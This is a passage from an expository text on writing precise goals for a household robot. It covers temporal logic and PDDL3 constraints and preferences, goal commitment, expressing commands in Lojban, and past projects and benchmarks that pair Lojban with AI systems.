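Another way to save work is to state the goal in the past tense and judge it at the end of the trace, as in "the cups have been put away, and the robot has never been in the nursery during a nap". *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo et al., 2020) shows that this exponentially reduces the computation needed to build the DFA. But the writer has to use past operators from the start, because converting between past and future forms also takes a lot of computation.

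### Ready-made patterns for robot missions

Even experts make mistakes with order. Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, take the requirement that a robot visit the kitchen and then the office. An engineer might write `F(kitchen ∧ F office)`. A robot that goes to the office, the kitchen and the office again satisfies this formula, because an office visit follows the kitchen visit. To rule out the earlier visit, the engineer has to add `(¬office) U kitchen`. The same device puts washing before storing:

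`(¬in(cup1, cupboard)) U washed(cup1)`

To save engineers from solving such problems repeatedly, Menghi and his co-authors collected 245 mission requirements from robotics papers published between 2013 and 2017. They grouped the recurring problems into 22 patterns, each with a template in LTL. Some of them, applied to the house, are:

| Pattern | Template | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visit | F a ∧ F b | Go to the kitchen and the hall, in either order |
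| Patrolling | GF a ∧ GF b | Keep returning to both rooms |
| Global avoidance | G ¬a | Never enter the nursery |
| Future avoidance | G(c → G ¬a) | Once the baby has fallen asleep, never enter the nursery again |
| Past avoidance | (¬a) U c | Stay out of the nursery until the baby wakes |
| Delayed reaction | G(c → F a) | Whenever the doorbell rings, go to the hall sooner or later |
| Wait | a U c | Stay in the hall until the baby wakes |

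Three of these patterns forbid a place, but none of them matches the nursery rule. Global avoidance keeps the robot out even when the baby is awake. Future avoidance rejects the late trace, because the robot enters at step 4, after a nap has begun. Past avoidance accepts the late trace but protects only the first nap. The right formula, `G(asleep → ¬nursery)`, follows another pattern in the catalogue, instantaneous reaction, with "not in the nursery" as the reaction. Templates prevent mistakes in notation, but it is still easy to choose the wrong template.

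Menghi and colleagues could produce 1,154 of 1,251 existing mission specifications (about 92 per cent) from their patterns. Those specifications came from robot development tools and research publications, so the figure measures how well the patterns cover what engineers already write in temporal logic, and household requests may be different. The templates also assume infinite traces. On a finite trace, the patrolling formula would require the robot to be in both rooms at the last step.

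### Constraints and preferences in PDDL3

PDDL acquired conditions on the whole trace in its third version, written for the 2006 planning competition. Gerevini and Long (2005), in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, changed the definition of a valid plan, so that the goal applies to the entire sequence of states. A condition without a time operator keeps its old meaning and applies at the end. The new operators include `always`, `sometime`, `at-most-once`, `sometime-before` and `within`, which sets a deadline. The nursery rule needs only the first:

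`(always (imply (asleep) (not (robot-in nursery))))`

Word order matters here, as it did with "for every" and "there is". If `sometime` comes before `forall`, all the cups must be in the cupboard at the same moment. If `forall` comes first, each cup must be there at some moment, but the moments can differ.

PDDL3.0, the competition version, has no "until" or "next" and limits how writers can nest the operators. In *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (2006), Gerevini and Long explain that they left out "next" partly because the next change of state may come from an unrelated action elsewhere in the plan. Planning.wiki, a reference site for the language, rates planners' support for this reduced set of constraints as medium and its use as low.

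PDDL3 also has preferences, which are conditions that a plan may violate at a price. They offer a way to settle the conflict over the nursery cup. In the fragment below, the nursery rule is compulsory, while putting every cup away and carrying cups only during the nap are preferences:

```
(:goal (forall (?c - cup)
         (preference away (in ?c cupboard))))
(:constraints (and
  (always (imply (asleep) (not (robot-in nursery))))
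  (preference nap-only
    (always (imply (carrying) (asleep))))))
(:metric minimize
  (+ (* 3 (is-violated away))
     (* 2 (is-violated nap-only))))
```

Each cup left out adds a penalty of 3, and carrying cups outside the nap adds a penalty of 2, however many the robot carries. One plan puts the two kitchen cups away during the nap and stops. A longer plan also fetches the nursery cup once the baby is awake.

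| Plan | Cups left out | Carries outside the nap | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the kitchen cups | 1 | no | 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 3 |
| Fetch the nursery cup later | 0 | yes | 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2 |

The longer plan is better, but if the parent raises the penalty for carrying outside nap time from 2 to 4, the shorter one is. A plan that enters the nursery during the nap is invalid regardless of the penalties.

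The position of `forall` also affects the penalty. Gerevini and Long count one violation for each object that violates the preference when `preference` is inside `forall`, and one in total when it is outside. With a single preference for all three cups, the penalty would be 3 whether the agent left one cup out or did nothing all day.

Weights are hard to set when one term in the metric has no upper limit. If the metric adds up minutes, a long enough delay will outweigh any fixed penalty. Gerevini and Long suggest replacing the total time T with 1 − 1/T, which grows with T but never reaches 1. A violation with a penalty of 1 then always outweighs time, and time affects the choice only between plans that are otherwise equal.

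### Formulas that are true for the wrong reason

`G(asleep → ¬nursery)` is true of any trace in which `asleep` is never true. This is harmless if the baby is awake all day. But `asleep` is also never true if the baby monitor is unplugged and the robot treats unlisted atoms as false, and the robot can then drive past the cot at nap time without breaking its rule. One can detect this by checking whether `asleep` was true at any step of the trace. The check should not be part of the robot's goal, because a planner given `F asleep` as a goal will look for ways to send the baby to sleep.

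Another common error is to write "eventually" for something that should last. `F tidy` is true once the cups have been in the cupboard for a single step. The table compares it with two stronger goals on three traces:

| Cups away at steps 1 to 5 | F tidy | Tidy at the last step | F tidy ∧ G(tidy → G tidy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no, yes, no, no, no | true | false | false |
| no, yes, no, no, yes | true | true | false |
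| no, yes, yes, yes, yes | true | true | true |

The last formula means that the cups go in and never come out again, which is too strict for a family that uses them. A goal to put the cups back after use would suit the family better. On a finite trace, however, `G(¬tidy → F tidy)` again requires only that the cups be away at the end, so the goal needs a time limit. In PDDL3, the writer can use `always-within` to require that whenever a cup is out, all the cups are back in the cupboard within a certain time.

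People also forget to state deadlines. On an infinite trace, watching the robot can never prove `F tidy` false, because a robot that has done nothing for a week might still start tomorrow. On a finite trace, the only deadline is the end of the trace, which may come much later than the parent intended. `(within 10 …)` in PDDL3 sets a limit, but if the plan's actions have no durations, the 10 counts plan steps, not minutes. The deadline can also be an event, as in `(¬bedtime) U tidy`. This is safe only if the robot can't influence the event, since otherwise it could delay bedtime to meet the deadline.

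### When to keep a goal and when to drop it

A formula separates good traces from bad ones, but an agent partway through a trace must also decide whether to keep trying. *Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines a persistent goal partly by when the agent may drop it. An agent has φ as a persistent goal if it has chosen to make φ true later, believes that φ is not true yet, and will keep this choice at least until it believes either that φ is true or that φ can never become true.

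Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call an agent that gives up only on these two grounds "fanatically committed". Such a robot, if it were collecting cups for a party, would carry on after the hosts had cancelled the party. Cohen and Levesque also allow a commitment to depend on another condition, such as "guests are coming", and the agent can drop the goal when it no longer believes the condition holds. All these tests use the agent's beliefs, so a robot that wrongly believes the last cup is on the shelf will stop too early.

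Programming languages for agents build such rules into their goal types. An agent drops an achievement goal once the goal is met, but it must keep a maintenance goal in memory even when there is nothing to do. If a programmer codes "keep the cups in the cupboard" as an achievement goal, the robot drops the goal as soon as the last cup goes in.

In a more detailed scheme, the goal lifecycle, an agent formulates a goal, selects it, expands it into a plan, carries out the plan and evaluates events along the way. If something goes wrong, it can repair the plan, make a new one, defer the goal or formulate another. Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha (2026), in *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle*, implement this with a planner that breaks large tasks into smaller ones until it reaches actions the agent can perform. They give each goal a success condition, a condition under which it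 is unachievable, and a place for a deadline. The agent drops the goal if either condition becomes true, even halfway through the plan. In the kitchen, this would stop the robot from looking for a cup that somebody else had already put away.

The agent keeps its goals in a stack and works on the top one. A new goal goes on top, and the interrupted goal stays below it until the agent can return to it. This is simple, but it gives priority to the newest goal. A robot with a serious old duty and a trivial new one would start with the trivial one unless the designer prevented it.

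Rizzo and her co-authors tested the scheme on a simulated boat that rescues 18 people from the coasts of nine islands, two at a time, while waves can knock passengers overboard. When the boat reached its base with fewer people than expected, one version of the agent formed a new goal to go back and search for them, and the other did not. With unlimited time and waves on at least 10 per cent of the sea, the version that went back saved many more people but took longer. With a limit of 1,000 time steps, the two versions saved almost the same share, and going back gave a small advantage only when waves covered 30 or 40 per cent of the sea. The value of taking up a new goal can therefore depend heavily on the deadline. The experiment can't show whether this design is better than others, because it compares the agent only with a version of itself that lacks one goal.

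## Stating a goal in Lojban

Lojban is a constructed language designed to give every correct sentence exactly one grammatical structure. People can speak it, and programs can parse it much as they parse computer code.

### From Loglan to Lojban

James Cooke Brown began work on Loglan, a "logical language", in 1955 to find out whether the language people speak influences how they think. He later claimed copyright in parts of the language, and some of its users left to start their own version, Lojban. In 1987 they founded the Logical Language Group, which kept most of Loglan's grammar and replaced its whole vocabulary. A program built the new root words from sounds in Mandarin, English, Hindi, Spanish, Russian and Arabic, giving more weight to languages with more speakers. Lojban has about 1,350 root words.

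The group completed its definition of Lojban in 1997, when the first edition of John Cowan's *The Lojban Reference Grammar* appeared. The group planned to leave the definition unchanged for at least five years. Loglan also survived, and *Proposed Reference Grammar of the Loglan Language* (Holmes, 2022) lists its main changes since 1989.

The designers used computers to test the grammar for ambiguity. Volunteers have since written parsers such as jbofi'e, camxes and ilmentufa, which work out how the words of a sentence fit together. Someone writing a goal can use a parser to check each sentence's structure before giving the goal to an agent.

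### Predicates with numbered places

A Lojban sentence consists of a predicate and the things it relates. The second chapter of the reference grammar, *A Quick Tour of Lojban Grammar, With Diagrams*, illustrates this with "John is the father of Sam", "John hits Sam" and "John is taller than Sam". English expresses these relations with a noun, a verb and an adjective, but all three sentences have the same structure in Lojban.

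Each predicate has a fixed number of places in a fixed order. The definitions of `tavla` and `klama` below come from the same chapter. The others come from a draft dictionary of September 1994. Debian, a free software project, keeps a copy of it.

| Predicate | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tavla, "talk" | talker | audience | topic | language | |
| klama, "go" | traveller | destination | origin | route | means |
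| bevri, "carry" | carrier | cargo | destination | origin | path |
| kabri, "cup" | cup | contents | material | | |
| bartu, "outside" | thing that is outside | what it is outside of | | | |

`mi tavla do` means "I talk to you", with `mi` ("I") in the first place and `do` ("you") in the second. The speaker can leave off the topic and the language because they come last. To skip a place in the middle, the speaker says `zo'e`, which stands for an unspecified value, so `mi tavla zo'e ti` means "I talk to someone about this".

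This resembles the notation of formal logic, where the meaning of `in(cup1, cupboard)` also depends on the order of its arguments. McCarthy's `go(desk,car,walking)` gives an origin, a destination and a means, and `klama` has places for these three and for the traveller and the route.

A speaker turns a predicate into a description by putting `le` in front of it. For example, `le tavla` means "the talker", and `le kabri` means "the cup" or "the cups", since Lojban nouns don't have to show number.

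### Commands as statements to make true

Commands use the word `ko`. Like `do`, it refers to the listener, but it turns a statement about the listener into an order. According to the lesson *Commands, Questions, and Possessives*, `bajra` ("run") by itself means something like "Look! Someone runs". Sentences that begin with the predicate are remarks on something the speaker has noticed, like the English "Smoke!". A word-for-word translation of "Carry the cups to the shelf" would therefore mean that someone is carrying the cups, not that the listener should carry them.

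`do klama le zarci` states that you go to the store. The reference grammar literally glosses the order `ko klama le zarci` as "Make 'you go to the store' true!" The order resembles a planner's goal formula, which also specifies a condition to make true.

The listener does not have to be the one who performs the main action. In another example from the grammar, `mi viska le prenu poi prami ko`, the speaker is the one who sees:

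| mi | viska | le prenu | poi | prami | ko |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | see | the person | who | loves | you (command) |

The order literally means "make 'I see the person that loves you' true", or in natural English, "Show me the person who loves you!" It specifies the outcome, and the listener can choose how to bring it about. Similarly, `le kabri cu jibni ko` means "make it true that the cups are near you". A robot can obey by fetching the cups or by driving up to the table they are on.

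When the predicate is an action, the sentence is further from describing a goal-state. `ko bevri le kabri le kajna` means "make it true that you carry the cups to the shelf". If the parent has already put the cups on the shelf, the wanted state exists, but the robot has not carried anything. To obey the sentence literally, the robot would have to take the cups down and carry them back.

A writer can name the state instead by using `nu`, which turns a statement into an event or state that another predicate can refer to:

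`ko kurji le nu le kabri cu cpana le kajna`

This means "attend to the cups being on the shelf". `cpana` means "be on top of", and `kurji` means to take care of or attend to a person, object or event. The sentence describes the right state, but it is a command only to attend to that state, which is weaker than achieving it. The closest match to a planner's goal is the plain statement `le kabri cu cpana le kajna`, "the cups are on the shelf", which contains no command.

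### The cups and the nursery

The parent's command was "Put the cups in the cupboard and keep out of the nursery while the baby sleeps." In the version below, a shelf replaces the cupboard and "baby room" stands for the nursery. One can build it in five steps:

1. `ko bevri le kabri le kajna`, "carry the cups to the shelf". The listener, the cups and the shelf fill the first three places of `bevri`.
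2. `ko bartu le cifnu kumfa`, "be outside the baby room".
3. `le cifnu cu sipna`, "the baby sleeps". The word `cu` marks the start of the predicate. Without it, `le cifnu sipna` would be "the baby sleeper", a description with no statement attached.
4. `ca le nu le cifnu cu sipna`, "at the time of the baby sleeping". `le nu` makes the sleep an event, and `ca` places something else at the same time.
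5. `.ije`, "and", joins the two commands.

The result is:

`ko bevri le kabri le kajna .ije ko bartu le cifnu kumfa ca le nu le cifnu cu sipna`

| Lojban | Word for word |
|---|---|
| ko bevri | you (command) carry |
| le kabri | the cup or cups |
| le kajna | the shelf |
| .ije | and |
| ko bartu | you (command) are-outside |
| le cifnu kumfa | the baby room |
| ca le nu | at-the-time-of the event-of |
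| le cifnu cu sipna | the baby sleeps |

### What the grammar fixes

In the English command, "while the baby sleeps" could limit one duty or both. In the Lojban version it limits only the second, because `.ije` starts a new statement and the time phrase is inside that statement. To limit both duties, the parent can say the phrase twice:

`ko bevri le kabri le kajna ca le nu le cifnu cu sipna .ije ko bartu le cifnu kumfa ca le nu le cifnu cu sipna`

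The grammar also fixes how words group in compounds. In English, a "small baby room" could be a small nursery or a room for small babies. Lojban groups compounds from the left, so `cmalu cifnu kumfa` is a room that has to do with a small baby. Putting `bo` between the last two words groups them first, so `cmalu cifnu bo kumfa` is a small nursery.

Phrases can also have end markers, which, as *Diagrammed Summary of Lojban Grammar* explains, make the sentence's structure clear. Speakers leave most of them out, but sometimes a marker changes the meaning. Suppose the parent wants only the cups that are on the table:

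`ko bevri ro da poi kabri gi'e cpana le jubme ku'o le kajna`

Here `ro da poi` means "every X that", and the condition is that X is a cup and is on the table. `ku'o` ends this condition, so `le kajna` (the shelf) is the destination of the carrying. If the parent forgets `ku'o`, the shelf becomes part of the condition, where it fills the third place of `cpana`, which is for a frame of reference. The robot then has no stated destination. A parser would accept both sentences and find one structure for each, so it would help the parent catch the mistake only if the parent checked the structure.

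The order of "every" and "some" matters in Lojban as it does in logic. If there are several shelves, the parent can choose between two commands:

| Command | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `ko bevri ro le kabri su'o da poi kajna` | Carry every cup to a shelf, possibly a different one for each |
| `su'o da poi kajna zo'u ko bevri ro le kabri da` | There is a shelf to which you carry every cup |

`su'o` means "at least one". In the second command, the words before `zo'u` introduce the shelf first, so the command requires the same shelf for all the cups. English speakers often rely on context to make this distinction.

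Negation also follows a definite rule: `na` in front of a predicate negates the whole statement, including any "all" in it. `ko na bevri ro le kabri le kajna` means "make it false that you carry all the cups to the shelf", so the robot can obey by leaving one cup behind. To forbid carrying any of them, the parent has to replace `ro` ("all") with `su'o` ("at least one"). The English "Don't carry all the cups" could mean either.

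### One parse, several meanings

A parse shows which words belong together and which place each phrase fills. Two people who disagree about the parse of a correct Lojban sentence can settle it with a parser. They can still disagree about what the sentence requires, because the parse does not identify the cups, supply missing details or define the words.

The English command had eight readings because each of three points could be read two ways. The Lojban version makes clear what the time phrase modifies, which leaves four. "The cups" could still mean those on the table or all those in the house, and carrying them could still be a one-time task or a standing duty.

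The Lojban word `le` refers to whatever the speaker has in mind and chooses to describe with the words that follow. The reference grammar points out that when somebody says `le nanmu` ("the man"), a listener can't even conclude that there is a man, only that there is something the speaker calls one. Similarly, `le kabri` ("the cup" or "the cups") might include a vase that the family uses for juice. If the parent says `ro da poi kabri` ("every X that is a cup") instead, each thing really has to be a cup. But unless the context limits it, this phrase covers every cup in the world, so the parent has to add a condition, such as that the cup is on the table.

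Some pronouns have the same problem. In the grammar's example, "Alice goes to the store. `ko'a` is blue", `ko'a` can stand for anything. It is as likely to mean Alice as the store, though English speakers may assume it means the store. A speaker can avoid the ambiguity by assigning `ko'a` explicitly with `goi`, or by using `ri`, which repeats the last complete phrase of the right kind. Even `ko` doesn't specify how many listeners it refers to. If two robots hear the command, the grammar doesn't determine how they should divide the cups.

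Unfilled places also leave details open. According to *The Basic Components (sumti and selbri)*, a speaker who uses `zo'e` indicates that the place has a value but that it is unimportant or obvious. The command about the cups on the table leaves nine places unfilled:

| Predicate | Unfilled places |
|---|---|
| bevri, "carry" | origin, path |
| kabri, "cup" | contents, material |
| cpana, "on top of" | frame of reference |
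| jubme, "table" | material, supports |
| kajna, "shelf" | what it is attached to, purpose |

Most of these don't matter to the parent. The path does, because it could lead through the nursery. The contents could matter too, if the robot took the dictionary very literally. The dictionary defines `kabri` as a cup that contains something, and a speaker who leaves the place for the contents unfilled still implies that it has a value, so an empty cup would not count. A person would ignore this problem, but somebody who programs a robot with Lojban definitions has to decide whether to accept an empty cup.

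The list of places still helps someone writing a goal. Anyone who looks up `bevri` sees that it has a place for the path, and may notice that the command should mention one. An English dictionary entry for "carry" is less likely to remind the writer of the path.

Vague words work in a similar way. `jinsa` means that something is clean of a certain kind of dirt by a certain standard. If the parent asks for clean cups and leaves the second and third places, for the dirt and the standard, unfilled, the robot doesn't know whether a tea stain is acceptable. The parent can fill the second place with a word for tea. The empty third place shows that a standard is missing, but the parent still has to find one that the robot can test.

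A Lojban compound doesn't specify how its parts are related. The grammar's example is `bajra cutci`, "runner shoe", which most probably means a shoe for runners but could mean a shoe that runs. The parts must keep their literal meanings, so a "social butterfly" in Lojban has to be an insect. `cifnu kumfa` could mean a room intended for a baby or a room with a baby in it. These are usually the same room, but if the baby naps in the parents' bedroom while painters work in the nursery, the robot has to stay away from the painters under the first interpretation and from the baby under the second. The parent can instead describe the room in a clause or coin a single word with its own definition.

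### Time in the nursery rule

Lojban has words for tense, but speakers may leave them out, so `klama` can mean "goes", "went" or "will go". The command to carry the cups also has no deadline.

A less obvious problem is that the time phrase in the nursery rule may not cover the whole nap. The word `ca` corresponds to the root word `cabna`, which the 1994 dictionary defines as being "simultaneous with" or "during" something, with a note that either event may extend beyond the other. If `ca` has the same sense, a robot told to "be outside the baby room at the time of the baby sleeping" could stay outside for ten minutes and then go in while the baby is still asleep. The English word "while" usually rules this out, and so does the LTL formula `G(asleep → ¬nursery)`.

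A negative command is stricter:

`ko na klama le cifnu kumfa ca le nu le cifnu cu sipna`

This means "make it false that you go to the baby room at the time of the baby sleeping". Since `na` negates the whole statement, any trip to the room during the nap breaks the rule. But a robot that is already inside when the baby falls asleep has not gone there during the nap, so it can stay without breaking the rule. A parent who wants it to leave has to add another command.

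The negative version also works only if the parent has a single nap in mind. A phrase with `le` and no number in front means all the things the speaker is referring to. If the parent is thinking of three naps, the robot could obey the command by staying out during one and still go in during the other two. Writing `ca su'o le nu` instead of `ca le nu` fixes this, because `su'o` means "at least one" and the negated command then rules out going in during any of the naps. The parent could easily miss the mistake, and a parser would not detect it.

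### Translating Lojban into predicate logic

The reference grammar gives rules for rewriting parts of Lojban in a form close to predicate logic. The main step is to move words such as "every" and "some" to the front. *logic Language Draft 3.1*, an essay on the Lojban wiki, explains why this is necessary. In English and Lojban, "some man" goes in the same place in a sentence as "Socrates", but modern logic treats "some" as an operator on a whole formula.

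For the cups on the table, the rewriting goes as follows:

1. Start with `ko bevri ro da poi kabri gi'e cpana le jubme ku'o le kajna`.
2. Move the "every" phrase to the front and leave `da` in its place: `ro da poi kabri gi'e cpana le jubme ku'o zo'u ko bevri da le kajna`.
3. Replace the Lojban predicates with logical ones, treat the table and the shelf as named objects, and drop the unfilled places.

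This gives:

∀x((cup(x) ∧ on(x, table)) → carry(robot, x, shelf))

The formula is not quite equivalent to the Lojban sentence. In the reference grammar, "every X that is a cup" implies that there is at least one cup, so a full translation also needs ∃x(cup(x) ∧ on(x, table)). If the table is empty, the formula is true and the robot has nothing to do, but the Lojban sentence is false. To make it true, the robot would first have to put a cup on the table.

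To avoid implying that the things exist, the grammar suggests a conditional sentence. Its example, about people who go to the store and walk across a field, uses `go … gi`, "if and only if". This is too strong for the English sentence it translates, because it also means that everyone who walks across the field goes to the store. In the kitchen, it would mean that the robot may carry nothing to the shelf except cups from the table. The grammar's other rules provide a better version, which uses `ganai … gi`, "either not … or":

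`ro da zo'u ganai da kabri gi'e cpana le jubme gi ko bevri da le kajna`

For every X, either X is not a cup on the table or the robot carries X to the shelf. This has the same logical form as the formula, and it is true when the table is empty.

Dropping the unfilled places in step 3 was also a simplification. Translating each one as "there is something" would be inaccurate too, because the grammar distinguishes `zo'e viska mi`, where the listener has to work out from context who sees the speaker, from `da viska mi`, which only states that something does. A program can translate `da viska mi` from the sentence alone, but for `zo'e viska mi` it needs to know what the speaker and listener are thinking of. The same applies to `le`. According to the grammar, `le` is incompatible with logical reasoning from the description it introduces, and Lojban's words for emotions and attitudes often prevent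 deductions too. For example, we can't deduce from a speaker's hope that George will win an election whether he will.

People have translated parts of Lojban into predicate logic, but these translations are not a complete semantics, which would give the truth conditions of every sentence. HaskellWiki, a site about the programming language Haskell, compares Lojban with combinatory logic, which has no variables. The comparison is only an analogy, because Lojban does not use that logic's operators in the same way.

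The meaning of the common article `lo` has also caused difficulty. After the community revised it, a user asked on the mailing list in 2009 for a standard way to rewrite sentences with `lo` and numbers so that a computer could reason with them. Under a rule that another user had given, a number in front of a `lo` phrase counts the things the phrase refers to. A program applying this rule would still have to find out what those things were. For a household robot, somebody has to link `le kajna` to a particular shelf in the domain model before the planner can use the sentence.

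## Lojban and restricted English tried with machines

A Lojban parser shows how the words of a sentence fit together. To act on the sentence, a program also has to store the sentence's content, connect that content with information it already has and draw conclusions. A few people tried to build such programs, and others restricted English so that users would not have to learn a new vocabulary.

### JIMPE, a program that understood some Lojban

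JIMPE takes its name from the Lojban word for "understand". Speer and Havasi, in *Meeting the Computer Halfway*, described it in 2004 as a division of labour. The computer translates Lojban into logic, which is easier than translating English, and the user learns Lojban, which they expected to be easier than learning a system's programming language. JIMPE handled a sentence in four steps:

1. The parser built the sentence's single tree, or told the user that the sentence was ungrammatical.
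2. A second module turned the tree into a representation that was the same for any word order with the same meaning. JIMPE used this to work out what pronouns referred to.
3. A third module broke the result into predicates joined by "and", "or" and "not". It could attach a probability to each expression, because a speaker may leave details to the listener.
4. A database stored each object with every expression about it and the number of things it stood for, which could be vague, such as "many".

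In one conversation, a user typed `ganai la bab crino gi la erik blanu` ("if Bob is green, then Eric is blue") and then `la erik na blanu` ("Eric is not blue"). JIMPE replied that Bob was not green. In another, the user told it that books don't see and asked whether a book saw him. JIMPE treated the question as a special case of the general statement and answered no.

JIMPE had no dictionary. It used the grammar to identify `crino` and `blanu` as predicates and `bab` and `erik` as names, but it had no other information about them. It would have handled any other pair of predicates in the same way, and it had no rule that a blue thing is not red. In the kitchen, somebody would have to specify that a cup in the cupboard is not also on the table, much as the builders of STRIPS had to write a rule that an object in one place is not in another.

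The program also had to guess whether two phrases referred to the same thing. If a user mentioned "a dog" and then "the dog", JIMPE stored two objects and added a statement that they were probably the same. A wrong guess does little harm in conversation, but it could lead a robot to pick up the wrong cup.

JIMPE's rules covered about a quarter of the Lojban reference grammar, which Speer and Havasi compared to a novice's knowledge. Their examples are statements and questions, with no commands or plans, and they report no trials with users. JIMPE therefore showed that a small program could draw logical conclusions from Lojban sentences, but not that anyone could use Lojban to direct an agent.

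### Goertzel's case for teaching AI in Lojban

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, became interested in Lojban after struggling with English. His team was building Novamente, a system intended to become a general AI, one that can learn and reason across many subjects as people do. They had written a program called INLINK, which showed the user interpretations of an English sentence until the user confirmed one. This worked, but slowly, and the confirmed interpretation was often too complicated for Novamente to reason with. "Ben likes the Dead Kennedys" should have become a single relation, `likes`, between a person and a band. INLINK produced a more complicated set of relations, and the team had to write rules to simplify it.

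Goertzel had been studying Lojban for a week when he estimated, in *Lojbanic AI and the Chaotic Committee of Sub-Bens* (2005), that it would need between a tenth and a hundredth as much of this work. He expected the basic software resources for Lojban to take one person about nine months, and tools to help translate between Lojban and English to take another year. He also suggested training a team to enter biological knowledge in Lojban, so that a computer could reason with it.

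In *Lojban + OpenCog*, Goertzel (2012) argued for using Lojban with OpenCog, an open-source AI project. He divided language understanding into two kinds of problem. The first includes parsing sentences, choosing between the senses of a word and finding what a pronoun refers to. The second includes interpreting a sentence in context and recognising that two different sentences mean the same thing. He argued that researchers had spent so long on the first kind that they had hardly begun on the second, and that Lojban would almost eliminate the first. He also suggested that people could tell the system the same things in Lojban and English, and that the clearer Lojban version would help it learn the English.

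Earlier in the same exchange, Linas Vepstas, who had written question-answering software for English, had said that Lojban would fail at the same point as English. Suppose a program has stored the fact that John threw the green ball, and somebody asks who threw the ball. To match the question to the fact, the program has to ignore "green". Matching is harder when the fact and the question have quite different structures. Vepstas had started writing rules to convert one structure into another, but gave up after about half a dozen because he saw he would need thousands.

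His objection applies to goals. "Put every cup in the cupboard" and "leave no cup outside the cupboard" call for the same final state but have different parse trees in Lojban, as they do in English. Goertzel accepted that such problems would remain. He proposed to solve them in Lojban first and then use the solutions for English, and Vepstas agreed that this sounded plausible. The plan is reasonable for a research project but offers little to someone who needs a robot to obey a command now.

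The idea also reached the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the safety of advanced AI. A 2011 forum post claimed that the institute had proposed Lojban as an interface between people and a "friendly AI", one designed to act for people's benefit. A blog's copy of the institute's research page from April 2011, *Research Areas* (2011), largely supports the claim. The page recommends Lojban for communicating with early general AI systems and for instructing them, including about ethical behaviour. It adds that somebody would first have to modify a Lojban parser to produce logical expressions. The proposal closely resembles that of Goertzel, who was the institute's director of research in 2008.

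### English words in Lojban grammar

Learning Lojban takes time. Goertzel expected to need about six months to become a decent speaker, and much of the effort goes into vocabulary. Goertzel therefore outlined Loglish, which keeps Lojban's grammar and takes most of its other words from English. One of his examples is a command:

`ko get lo tape qui music`

The word `ko` makes the sentence an order, and `qui` introduces a word that shows which sense of the previous word the speaker means. The listener should therefore fetch a music tape, not a roll of sticky tape. Goertzel says `ko get lo cassette` would be easier. Similarly, a parent could ask for `lo cup qui drink` to get a drinking cup rather than a sports trophy.

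Another word, `fi'o`, labels a participant's role. `la Ben cu murder lo chicken fi'o weapon lo pliers` means that Ben murders chickens, using pliers as the weapon. In English, "with pliers" could describe either the killing or the chickens, but the Loglish sentence can be parsed only the first way.

Loglish's English words bring back some of the uncertainty that Lojban was designed to remove. To interpret `tape qui music`, a Loglish program would look up "tape" in WordNet, a database of English word senses, and choose the sense whose definition was closest to "music". It would match labels such as "weapon" to roles in FrameNet, a database of the participants in different kinds of event. Goertzel suspected that 99 per cent accuracy was achievable, but no Loglish parser existed when he wrote.

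He also proposed that once a speaker specified an unusual sense of a word, the word would keep that sense until the speaker changed it. If the parent talked about `cup qui trophy` at breakfast, `lo cup` in a later command to fetch it would mean the trophy. Anyone checking the command would have to read the earlier conversation too.

In *Lojban++*, Goertzel (2013) returned to the idea with a language first described in 2006, which he called a minor variation on Lojban. He argued that it would suit communication between people and early general AI, and proposed developing the software for it. Lojban had several hundred speakers at the time. In *Replacing Relex2Logic with Relex2Lojban*, Goertzel (2016) still thought that Lojban could have many uses with machines, but he saw no viable way to get a significant number of people to use it.

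### Few speakers and little text

One critic told Goertzel in 2005 that teaching an AI Lojban would be a waste of money. The critic argued that learning English would be good evidence that the system's design was right, but learning Lojban would prove nothing, because compilers already process artificial languages such as C++. Lojban also had very little text and very few speakers compared with English.

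Goertzel answered that programming languages can't convey everyday knowledge, and that Lojban was meant as a step towards English. He was sure that a system fluent in Lojban would learn English more easily than one with no language, but he did not claim that teaching Lojban first was the fastest route.

The critic had a point about intelligence, since parsing a language with an unambiguous grammar is a modest achievement. But a parent giving a robot a goal doesn't need proof that the robot is intelligent. The shortage of Lojban speakers matters more, because it limits who can write or check the goal.

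*ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) makes the shortage of text easier to assess. It collects sentences in 21 constructed languages with English translations, including 44,965 pairs for Lojban, and tests twelve language models on translation in both directions. Ten are open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further, and the other two are GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

The researchers scored the translations with chrF++, which compares a translation with a reference version. It counts the sequences of up to six characters and up to two words that the versions share, and a perfect match scores 100. They also trained some of the open models on the translated sentences. The table gives the scores of one such model, Qwen3.5-9B, before and after training on about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) for each language:

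| Language | From English, before | From English, after | Into English, before | Into English, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lojban | 9.0 | 43.5 | 19.0 | 46.3 |
| Klingon | 7.9 | 56.5 | 9.7 | 55.4 |
| Esperanto | 49.5 | 54.3 | 60.5 | 63.0 |
| Interlingua | 58.3 | 70.8 | 68.3 | 74.3 |

Before training, Qwen3.5-9B could hardly write Lojban. Esperanto and Interlingua were much easier for it, partly because their words resemble those of European languages. Lojban's root words also come from natural languages, but Brown's successors blended the sounds so thoroughly that few are recognisable.

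Training helped even smaller models a great deal. Qwen3.5-2B's score rose from 5.1 to 40.7 when translating into Lojban and from 9.2 to 42.2 when translating out of it. OLMo-2-13B's score in Lojban rose from 22.0 to 48.0. Training Qwen3.5-9B on all eight languages that had enough text took about seven hours on one graphics processor.

These results weaken the old objection about scarce text, because a model that has learned from other languages can pick up a fair amount of Lojban from fewer than 45,000 sentence pairs. But the trained Qwen3.5-9B still scored lower writing Lojban than writing any of the other seven languages. The scores also don't measure how often a translation had the right meaning.

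The stricter Lojban version of the nursery rule was `ko na klama le cifnu kumfa ca le nu le cifnu cu sipna`. If a model leaves out `na`, which negates the statement, the prohibition becomes an order to go into the nursery during the baby's nap. The other twelve words are correct, and the translation would still score about 91 out of 100.

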